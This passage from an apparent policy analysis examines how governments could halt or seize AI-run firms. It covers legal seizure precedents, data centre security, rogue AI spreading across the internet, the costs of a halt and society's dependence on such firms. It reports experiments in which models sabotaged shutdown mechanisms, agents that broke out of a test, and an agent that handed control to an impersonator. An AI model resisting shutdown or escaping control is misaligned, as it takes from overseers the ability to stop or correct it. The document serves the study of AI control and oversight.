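| The chips | Nothing can run on them | Chips bought earlier, if the order covers only sales | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | The local machines stop | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | The utility or data centre |

If the government ordered the developer of the kitchenware warehouse's AI manager to withdraw the model, the purchasing program would still run on the cloud provider's servers and might send out purchases the model had approved an hour earlier. It could also switch to another company's model if someone had set it up to. Stopping the firm would take matching government orders to the developer, the cloud provider and the warehouse, and Perez found no instrument that provides for a halt at several places at once.

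None of the 40 covers the servers on which an agent is deployed, the chips or the power supply. But Perez looked only at instruments written to govern AI. Other laws, such as Texas's Senate Bill 6 and the export rules on chips, cover some of these for other purposes.

Because the model and the program are separate, an agent's resistance to shutdown is also less alarming than it sounds. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. But a model can only produce output, and the program has to carry it out. Whoever controls the program's accounts and servers can therefore cut it off even if the model resists. In an AI-run firm, those accounts might belong to the firm, so a government would have to send the order to the firm's bank and cloud provider.

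Perez proposes an emergency power to order infrastructure companies, such as cloud providers and the services that host models, to halt a specified activity. Each order would give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting the system. The companies would have to agree on a plan before the system went into use. He also wants a secure way to confirm who is giving the order, because some agents stop too easily. In one documented case, an agent deleted its own files and handed over control to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

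### What a government would need beforehand

An order to one cooperative company requires little preparation. A general halt would need much more, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the paper in which Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on chip making, lists what governments would have to be able to do. The main capacities are these:

- *Locate the chips*, by tracking sales, gathering the chips into registered data centres and inspecting those sites.
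- *Control chip production*, which includes watching for new factories.
- *Monitor the chips' work*, so that inspectors can tell whether a site is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.
- *Watch the developers in other ways*, through mandatory reports, outside evaluators, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.
- *Prevent models from spreading*, by protecting their weights from theft and limiting which weights developers may publish.
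- *Restrict research* that would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips.
- *Respond to an emergency*, by finding and shutting down a system that has already escaped.

The capacities on the list are meant to stop people from building or running dangerous AI. Stopping firms that use ordinary AI is a different problem, and the firms in Critch's stories might not need a forbidden model. A government with every capacity on the list would still have to identify which permitted systems were running companies it wanted to stop, using information held in company registers, contracts and bank accounts rather than in data centres.

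The capacities on the list would help with the weaknesses of the June order. A government that knew where the chips were could send its order to the data centres as well as the developer, and if it could also monitor the chips' work, it could check whether they had obeyed. Limits on publishing model weights would keep down the number of parties an order had to reach. These capacities take years to build, which is why Barnett and colleagues want governments to start before deciding whether to call a halt. In late 2026 the United States had only parts of them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models, for example, but developers submit them voluntarily.

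## Seizing firms and data centres

Anthropic thought the order of June 2026 was wrong but obeyed it. If a firm refused such an order, the government would have to take control of it. That could mean taking legal control, by changing who has the right to direct the firm, or physical control, by putting the government's own people next to the machines. A government can have one without the other. Legal control might do little to change what an AI-run firm does, because its software might keep following old instructions whoever had the right to give new ones.

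### Legal control

A government can replace a company's directors with a receiver, a person or agency that runs the company. American bank regulators have done this many times. On Friday 10 March 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and made the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation its receiver, and customers could get their money again on Monday. The agency turned its legal control into practical control within a weekend because the bank's employees came to work and its computers accepted the agency's instructions.

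Nationalisation makes the state the owner, usually in return for compensation. If a statute allows it, a minister can also direct a company that somebody else still owns. In April 2025 Britain's Parliament met on a Saturday and passed such a statute for steel in one day, because it feared that the Chinese owner of the country's last blast furnaces would let them go out. The act let the business secretary give the company instructions and, if it disobeyed, send people into the steelworks by force.

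The steelworkers wanted the furnaces to stay lit, so the minister had willing workers on site. A receiver at an AI-run firm might have no such workers, and would need the passwords and signing keys that the managing system uses to spend money and give orders. The registry that Arbel and colleagues propose would help if the law let a receiver, as well as the registered owner, cancel the firm's master key.

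### The steel mills of 1952

In the United States, a president who wants to seize a company generally needs a statute. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and a few hours before a planned strike, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government, and they complied while the companies sued. Little changed on the factory floor.

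On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power when it wrote the 1947 labour law. Truman returned the steel mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Later courts have relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress. Congress has mostly been silent on AI-run firms. Perez points out that it has passed no law on stopping AI systems, and that the president's June 2026 executive order on AI doesn't specify who may halt a system in use. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't authorise a seizure either.

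A president might turn to older laws such as the Communications Act, which lets him close or take over facilities for wire communication in a war or under threat of war, with compensation for the owner. It is unclear whether this power covers data centres.

The government held the steel mills for eight weeks before it lost in the Supreme Court. A president who seized a data centre without authority might also have to give it back, but he could switch off the machines on the first day. Courts therefore do more to shorten an unlawful seizure than to prevent one. Fear of losing in court could still deter him, particularly if the government would have to pay for the damage.

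The companies in 1952 didn't resist physically, but Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, did in April 1944. He refused to leave his Chicago office after the government took over the business in a labour dispute, and two soldiers carried him out.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that switch and regulate electric current. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Its European factories process silicon wafers, and until 2025 most of the wafers went to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut them into chips and packaged them.

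At the end of September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used an emergency law from 1952 against Nexperia. His order forbade significant changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year, because the government feared that Wingtech would move them to China, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). Nexperia's European executives separately went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. The court suspended the Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under independent management.

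China responded within days by blocking exports from the Dongguan plant. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped a factory in Mexico. Nexperia's five Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from Nijmegen. *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nexperia accused the subsidiaries of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order after talks with Beijing, which had begun to ease its restrictions.

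In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ruled that its measures at Nexperia would last as long as a formal investigation, which could run until August 2029. By then the company's Dutch and Chinese halves could be separate businesses. After the Dutch side blocked the Chinese employees' accounts in March, the Chinese units built their own information systems, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In August their top executive said they had gone from losing their Dutch wafers to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in another state outlet. Both accounts come from the side that benefits from them, though Tom's Hardware also reports the production on 12-inch wafers.

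Each side has also gone to court in its own country. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in the Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. The court-appointed managers had proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese business and accept a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech rejected the proposal as "expropriation", according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

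In the dispute over Nexperia, Wingtech owns the company but can't direct it, and Nexperia can't direct its Chinese subsidiaries, although it owns all or nearly all of their shares. Wingtech's auditor couldn't verify 57% of Wingtech's assets, mostly because those assets are in Nexperia companies that Wingtech can't enter.

The Nexperia case answers three of the five questions. A single minister and a court could take control of the firm within days, but only where local staff and police obeyed them. The Chinese factories kept running afterwards and found other suppliers. The dispute first hurt carmakers that had no part in it, and later Nexperia, which lost control of the Chinese units and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The European side has since partly recovered,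 with revenue up 9.3% to $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026).

The case offers little evidence on the other two questions, target and speed, because everyone knew which company the Dutch government meant and nobody was trying to stop production. It also took a large state to make the minister back down. If an AI-run firm lost its headquarters, its factories in other countries could keep running, as Nexperia's Chinese units did, but the firm couldn't close a border to exports without a government's help. A production web might not need that help, since its own firms could refuse to supply the chips.

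### Would the great powers step in?

Nexperia split because two governments wanted different people to run it. Carl Shulman's objection to Critch's production web story concerns a danger that every government would share. In the comments on the story, he put the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. His world figure seems to adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, while the others don't. At market exchange rates, these countries produced more than half of the world's output, and they had an even larger share of AI and computing. They already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons far less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

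Shulman expects AI advisers to warn leaders of the danger in time, provided alignment works at least well enough that a government's own system won't lie to it about a coming catastrophe. An extremely capable adviser would tell leaders that uncontrolled firms, or countries that shelter them, were likely to kill everyone, including the leaders. At home, it would help officials find and suppress a company trying to overthrow them. Abroad, only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could accept large losses from slowing down and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compares their motive to the fear that has prevented nuclear war, and thinks it would be much stronger than the motive for cutting carbon emissions. He allows, however, that AI might let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anybody could block them.

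Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would each loosen their control over technology, step by step, until humans died out this century. He put the chance of one actor taking over the world at about 3% at most. In a reply to Christiano, he gave an example of how leaders could miss the process. Two countries, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A business subculture that cares only about efficiency grows up inside A, and each change it makes is too small to bring the leaders of A and B together to regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive until A threatens to dominate B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress it, and B allows a similar subculture to keep up.

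Christiano asked why the subculture would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for future influence. Critch answered that the easiest way for them to gain influence would be to copy the ruthless firms or buy into them. Christiano said this still didn't explain why those firms were better at gaining influence, and the two didn't settle the question.

Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with loyal AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to see how competition between company boards could lead to Critch's ending without an "extreme failure of 1-to-1 alignment", meaning AI systems that fail the people they work for, in governments as well as firms. Another commenter offered a counterexample in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems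 that are loyal but bad at judging threats, and a war starts too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AI systems powerful enough to be given that much authority should also be able to forecast the risk. The commenter thought leaders might trust them anyway because they did well at other things.

I think Shulman has the better argument on extinction, because a good forecaster can foresee the combined effect of steps that each look harmless. But leaders also have to believe the forecast, and in Christiano's story people stop listening to the watchdog systems' warnings. A government that expects its citizens to become rich but lose their influence also has far less reason to send in troops than one that expects them to die. Shulman's argument doesn't cover that milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a real possibility.

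It is also unclear how the great powers would respond to a firm protected by a nuclear-armed state. Barnett and colleagues review a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most destabilising AI projects. The same threat might work against a protected firm, but it would risk war with the state protecting it.

### Who guards a data centre

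The defences of Critch's "well-defended" facilities matter only once a government has decided to use force, and at present the government would almost certainly win. Data centre security is designed to stop thieves and saboteurs, not the state. A typical site has fences, cameras, locked doors and a few guards, who often carry no guns and would call the police if armed people arrived.

In September 2019, German police raided a former military bunker with five underground floors at Traben-Trarbach. Its operators rented servers to dark-web drug markets. About 650 officers took part, and they arrested some of the suspects at a local restaurant. The investigation had taken years, so gathering evidence was harder than seizing the building. An AI-run firm might have no managers to arrest, but it would also have nobody to keep police out unless it had robots that could.

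A state would lose such a contest only if something changed outside the building. For example, the firm might have an army. States already let some private companies have serious weapons. American nuclear plants employ heavily armed guards because federal rules require it, but these guards only have to hold off attackers until the police arrive. A firm that could also hold off the police would need far more weapons, and would have to collect them without the government noticing or while the government ignored it. Critch's version 1d assumes that the firms arm themselves so fast that nobody responds.

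The state's forces could also come to depend on the firm. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships with drones. Ukraine had no good substitute. An army whose communications, targeting and repairs ran on systems from AI-run firms could likewise be refused service, with no good substitute, when ordered to seize one of those firms. I find this more plausible than a private army because it needs no secrecy. Each contract would look like ordinary military procurement, and the firm would only have to stop providing a service.

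A government could guard against this at moderate cost by keeping some police and army units that can work without AI suppliers. It would also have to keep people in command. Soldiers can protect citizens by refusing an unlawful order, but a force of machines loyal to the government would be better at seizing a firm that had bought its guards' loyalty. Protecting citizens from unlawful orders therefore conflicts with being able to seize such firms, and none of the failure stories discusses how to balance the two.

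### Software that has left the building

Seizing a data centre stops only the software inside it. Once copies have spread, the first difficulty is knowing what has happened. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, participants played senior officials advising the American president during a worldwide cyberattack. A week passed in the game before they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for no known reason. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies working out who was responsible as a key need before any international response.

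Ordinary malicious software can already outlast an organised effort to remove it. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. An alliance of companies blocked most of the internet addresses it used to fetch instructions, but hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it years later, even though the worm could not devise new ways to hide.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He examined three last resorts and found none of them reliable:

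- *Electromagnetic pulses.* Nuclear explosions high above the ground can damage electronics over a wide area. Covering the United States alone with a strong pulse would take dozens of them, ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. The damage to power grids might hurt people more than the AI.
- *An internet shutdown.* The internet has no central switch, and many of the companies that carry its traffic are outside the United States. A capable AI system might find routes that people wouldn't. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.
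- *Hunter software.* Specialised AI tools could spread in the same way and either delete the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. They don't exist yet, and they might get out of control themselves.

A single country can cut itself off from the internet. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country went offline within about an hour and stayed offline for five days. But Egypt had only a few large providers, all under the same government's authority.

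The Welchia worm, released in 2003, is a small precedent for hunter software. It broke into computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install the security update that would keep Blaster out. Its traffic clogged networks, including the one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Vermeer thinks that where officials can identify the machines, a better option is to cut power to a group of data centres or a whole region. A regional blackout would affect everyone else before the servers. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, most data centres kept running on diesel generators, while homes lost power and phone masts later stopped working.

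His conclusions apply to an extreme case, a system that can survive without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures and attempts to deter or persuade the system, though he thinks both are probably essential. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, because improvised action by one government would be risky and probably insufficient. Barnett and colleagues suggest cheaper preparations, such as finding and fixing security flaws in advance, telling the public not to cooperate with a rogue system, and building fail-safes into stock markets, power grids and supply chains.

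Escaping to other computers would help an AI-run firm less than it would help a rogue program with no business to run. The system that manages the kitchenware warehouse could copy itself to thousands of home computers, but the police could still seize its robots, stock and bank account. The copies would probably run slowly, since large models need fast chips with fast connections between them, but they could still trade online, hire people and attack computers, so the danger wouldn't end with the seizure. To run warehouses again, though, they would need someone to sell or rent them buildings, machines and power.

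## Dependence on AI-run firms and the cost of a halt

Anyone who refused to sell buildings or power to an AI-run firm would also lose whatever that firm supplied. That loss hardly matters if the firm sells kitchenware. If it grows food or processes payments, people may be able to stop it but choose not to, because stopping it would hurt them. The shortage of car chips put similar pressure on the Dutch minister over Nexperia.

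### When a halt looks worthwhile

To the people deciding on it, a halt looks worthwhile as long as

*p* × *H* > *s* × *L*

The left side is the expected loss from letting the firms run, where *p* is the decision-makers' estimate of the chance that this ends in a catastrophe and *H* is the size of that catastrophe. The right side is the loss from the halt, where *s* is the share of essential supply (food, water, power, medicine and payments) that would stop with the firms and *L* is the loss if all of it stopped. Dividing both sides by *L* gives *pH*/*L*, the largest share that could stop before the loss from a halt exceeded the expected loss from letting the firms run.

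The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing all essential supply, so *H* = 10 and *L* = 1, and leaders put *p* at 2%. They could then justify stopping up to 20% of supply. AI-run firms provide 5% of supply at the start, and their share doubles every two years. In year 8, leaders see proof of the danger and raise *p* to 5%.

| Year | Share that would stop (*s*) | Cost of a halt (*sL*) | Expected loss from carrying on (*pH*) | Is a halt worthwhile? |
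|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Break-even |
| 6 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 | No |
| 8, with proof | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | No |
| 8, with proof and *L* halved | 80% | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes |

A halt stops being worthwhile in year 4. The proof raises the maximum share at which a halt is worthwhile to 50%, but by then the firms provide 80%. If society had kept enough human-run capacity to halve *L*, a halt would be worthwhile again in year 8. With that capacity in place from the start, a halt would have remained worthwhile until year 6 even without the proof.

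The condition is crude because it treats harm as proportional to the share that stops. Stocks in shops and warehouses can cover a small gap for days, while losing payments alone could close businesses that are otherwise working. *L* is also unlikely to stay constant. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. The knowledge needed for a fallback could therefore start to disappear while AI-run firms' share is still small.

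People can also fail to order a halt that would be worthwhile. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though stopping the escalator would barely have inconvenienced them. A transit employee finally pressed it, but the man died ten days later. In year 0 of the example, a halt would prevent four times the loss it caused, but somebody would still have to decide on it.

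Who decides also matters, because a country that halts alone removes only part of the danger. Suppose ten similar countries each face the numbers in the table, and a halt in one of them removes a tenth of the danger. A country halting alone in year 0 would avoid an expected loss of 0.02 at a cost of 0.05, so all ten would carry on. If they halted together, each would avoid an expected loss of 0.2, four times the cost.

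### If the loss is extinction

In the stories that end with everyone dead, *H* should be far more than ten times *L*. If it is a thousand times *L*, any chance of that outcome above 0.1% justifies stopping all essential supply. Dependence on the firms therefore can't by itself explain why people in those stories never call a halt. The explanation also requires that people doubt the danger, that countries or companies decide separately, or that the firms can defend themselves. Most of the stories include at least one of these.

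The objection is arithmetically correct, but leaders would find it hard to act on. If a government halted essential supply at every warning with a 0.1% chance of being true, about 999 of every 1,000 halts would be unnecessary. Each would certainly harm voters, and some could kill people. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the most severe class of response to a rogue AI includes shutting down power and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome. But Gruetzemacher also expects decision-makers to be more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. He gives no evidence for this, although it fits how the Dutch minister and OpenAI's board behaved.

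The objection is much weaker against the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stay rich but lose their influence. Many voters might consider that less bad than a year without reliable food or power. *H* would then be smaller than *L*, and stopping everything at once wouldn't be justified even if that outcome were certain.

### Half a day without part of Amazon's cloud

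Nobody has halted a large group of AI-run firms, so the best evidence on the cost comes from failures of the computing that businesses share. One such failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in the Northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Programs could no longer find the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two copies of a program that updates the database's addresses. A slow copy replaced the current addresses with an old set, and another copy then deleted that set because it was out of date.

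Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them, and when it tried to reconnect to them all, work piled up faster than it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the machines selectively. Some customers' data-analysis systems stayed down until the next morning.

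The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and most Amazon services went down along with thousands of websites. People trying to reach call centres that used AWS heard busy tones or silence. The internet-monitoring company Ookla received more than 17 million reports of trouble at 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. The number of reports is a poor measure of how much anyone lost.

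Servers already running in Virginia stayed up throughout, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. Other fallbacks failed. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but part of it began giving wrong answers, which locked out legitimate customers. The designers had planned only for that part to give no answer. Some customers also couldn't sign in to AWS in other regions, because the sign-in process depended on computers in Virginia.

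The outage shows how many organisations can depend on one component without planning for its loss, but it probably understates the cost of a long halt. It lasted half a day, AWS was working to end it, and farms and power stations kept running. On the other hand, the outage caught everybody unprepared, whereas a government could warn people before a planned halt.

Direct measurements of dependence on AI are scarcer. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, cites a survey of British financial firms published in November 2024, in which about three-quarters used AI. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction ran without people. The firms could probably have gone back to older methods then, but the figures are two years old. Shelby is more worried that many firms rely on the same few AI suppliers. Each firm sees only its own contract, so none can tell how much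 of the industry would stop at the same time.

### How long the firms could do without people

AI-run firms also depend on people. If everyone stopped working, power stations would have no operators and nobody would repair the grid. Once the grid failed, most data centres would have a day or two of diesel. A few with solar panels and batteries might run much longer, until a pump or cable broke and no robot could replace it.

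Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has proposed a milestone for when this would change. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a group of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. To stay running, they would need robots to maintain the buildings and the power supply. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build new power plants. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

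In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never will. His median estimate is 50 years.

- *Robots.* Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are held back mainly by their software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. He saw delivery robots work well on a university campus six years earlier and expected them everywhere soon, but they still aren't.
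- *Unwritten knowledge.* Lee suspects that if every worker in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the textbooks and machines intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could relearn much of it by trial and error.

Lee's evidence comes from products that already worked as prototypes, so it is a good guide to how slowly machines spread. It is less informative about a period in which AI systems do much of the engineering, which Cotra's forecast depends on. She expects AI to automate AI research within a few years and then to learn physical skills from far less data. Even she put the chance of self-sufficient AI arriving by 2026 at only 2.5%, according to a summary of her forecasts for the year in Planned Obsolescence.

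Software is also some way from surviving by itself. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI agents couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July went further than that finding might suggest, but OpenAI could still switch them off.

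The number of people the firms need matters more for a halt than the date when they need none. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted. Lee can imagine an AI system running a whole society by telling workers with cameras and earpieces what to do, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks it would still need far more than a few thousand workers, because a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the 1% of the work that robots can't do.

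As long as the firms need human workers, those workers could also stop them by staying at home, without a court order or cutting the power. But organising this would be hard with tens of millions of workers in many countries, all living on the firms' wages. A workforce of a few thousand could organise more easily, but Cotra points out that the AI systems would then need to coerce or win over only that many people.

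### Needing each other

People could become unable to withstand a halt long before the firms could operate without people. A later Planned Obsolescence post distinguishes the share of output an industry would lose without its humans from the share it would lose without its machines, two measures that people often confuse. Every major industry would lose 100% of its output without humans, as has always been the case. Farming would probably lose well over 90% without machines. The two figures don't have to add up to 100%, because output depends on both people and machines.

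Cotra names three stages on the way to full automation. At adequacy, machines can produce something, however little, without humans. At parity, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would increase output. A halt can become too harmful to carry out before any industry reaches adequacy. If AI-run firms managed all the farms and employed human labourers, people couldn't stop the firms without risking hunger, even though the firms still needed human workers to survive.

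This mutual dependence gives people some protection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that suffer repeated shocks, such as breakdowns, and need humans to restore them. If the systems drove human numbers down, they would get less help recovering from the next shock and would shrink too, which would let the human population recover. This protection ends once the systems can restore themselves. Until then, it only protects people from being wiped out, and AI-run firms could keep their human workers alive and still ignore what they want.

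Workers could lose their influence over AI-run firms as investors before they lose it as employees. These firms need investment, and part of it comes from workers' savings from wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) analyses the point at which automation produces enough income to fund its own growth without those savings. After that point, workers couldn't slow the firms by investing elsewhere, although the firms might still need millions of them for repairs.

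### Fallbacks that don't use AI

A fallback that works without AI lowers *L*. Gruetzemacher would start with food, medicines and backup power. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people need to keep the relevant skills and test the switch to the fallback, because a society that is technically able to stop a system may still be under strong pressure to keep it running.

In March 2019, ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays, hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro, and workers switched many operations to manual control. Within days, the division that makes aluminium profiles was back to about half of its normal output, while the one that makes doors, windows and façades had almost stopped. A fallback that halves the loss in one business may therefore do very little in another, even within the same company.

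Competition discourages firms from paying for fallbacks. Shelby argues that a fallback without staff or money behind it gives no protection, and that one that relies on a manual process the company has since dismantled is fictional. But a firm that keeps people trained to do work its AI system already does has higher costs than its rivals. In Critch's account, the same pressure made boards drop their check-ins. A rule that applied to every firm would remove that pressure.

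Shelby thinks many firms still check whether their AI is accurate and fair without asking what would happen if it disappeared. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a legal duty to provide a minimum service without AI, and found no existing rule that requires it. Finance has the beginnings of such a rule. British regulators require banks and insurers to identify their important services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The EU has had similar rules since January 2025. Regulators could add the sudden loss of every AI system to the scenarios.

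A minimum service is much cheaper than a full replacement. A bank could let customers withdraw cash and pay bills without being able to approve new mortgages. For a halt, officials would need to know whether that minimum could last for months, much longer than most outage plans cover.

### Stopping in the right order

Stopping everything at once can be dangerous. In August 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey knocked out the power and then the backup generators at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant stored organic peroxides, which have to stay cold, and over the next few days they caught fire. Perez uses a process plant as his example of a sequenced shutdown, in which operators stop the parts in a safe order.

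A government could halt AI-run firms in a similar way. It might first forbid them to buy more chips or take over more suppliers. Then it could close the firms that people can easily do without, and keep those that supply food, water, power and payments running until human-run replacements had worked for some time. In year 8 of the invented example, the firms provide 80% of essential supply, and a halt is tolerable only if they provide less than 50%. If the government froze their growth and moved ten percentage points of supply a year to human-run producers, it would reach that threshold in three years.

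A slow halt also gives the firms time to resist, which is three years in this example. Gruetzemacher's paper helps with this choice by separating AI systems that deliberately undermine human control from those that slip out of control through speed, competition or people's dependence on them. He recommends measures against the first kind that escalate until the threat is gone. He recommends circuit breakers for the second kind, which are automatic stops that officials design in advance, like those that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast. Critch's production web mostly fits the second description until its facilities become well defended, so a gradual halt would suit its early years better than its late ones.

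A restart also has to be done in stages. The AWS engineers had to limit incoming work because reconnecting every server at once had jammed the system. Officials lifted the June order against Anthropic in stages too, and Perez says current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of planned restart.

### Separate buildings for AI

If AI chips were in separate buildings with their own power lines, a utility could disconnect them without shutting down the ordinary servers that hospitals and banks use. This would lower *s* even if nobody built a replacement.

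Since the largest AI developers already fill whole sites, separation would mostly affect the chips that cloud companies keep beside their customers' data. Moving these chips shouldn't add much delay, because a signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 km through optical fibre and back. Inspectors would also have to decide which chips count. Scher and Thiergart suggest classifying certain chip models as AI chips, as American export controls already do, and ignoring sites with few of them. That rule would miss AI-run firms that needed only small AI models on ordinary servers.

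Housing AI in separate buildings doesn't help if software elsewhere depends on it. A hospital might keep its records on an ordinary server that sends each prescription to an AI model in another building for checking, and cutting off the AI building could then stop the hospital's pharmacy. The AWS outage spread this way when a fault in Virginia kept customers in other regions from signing in. Operators can look for such links by switching off the AI building for an hour and seeing what else stops. American hospitals already run their emergency generators every month to test them.
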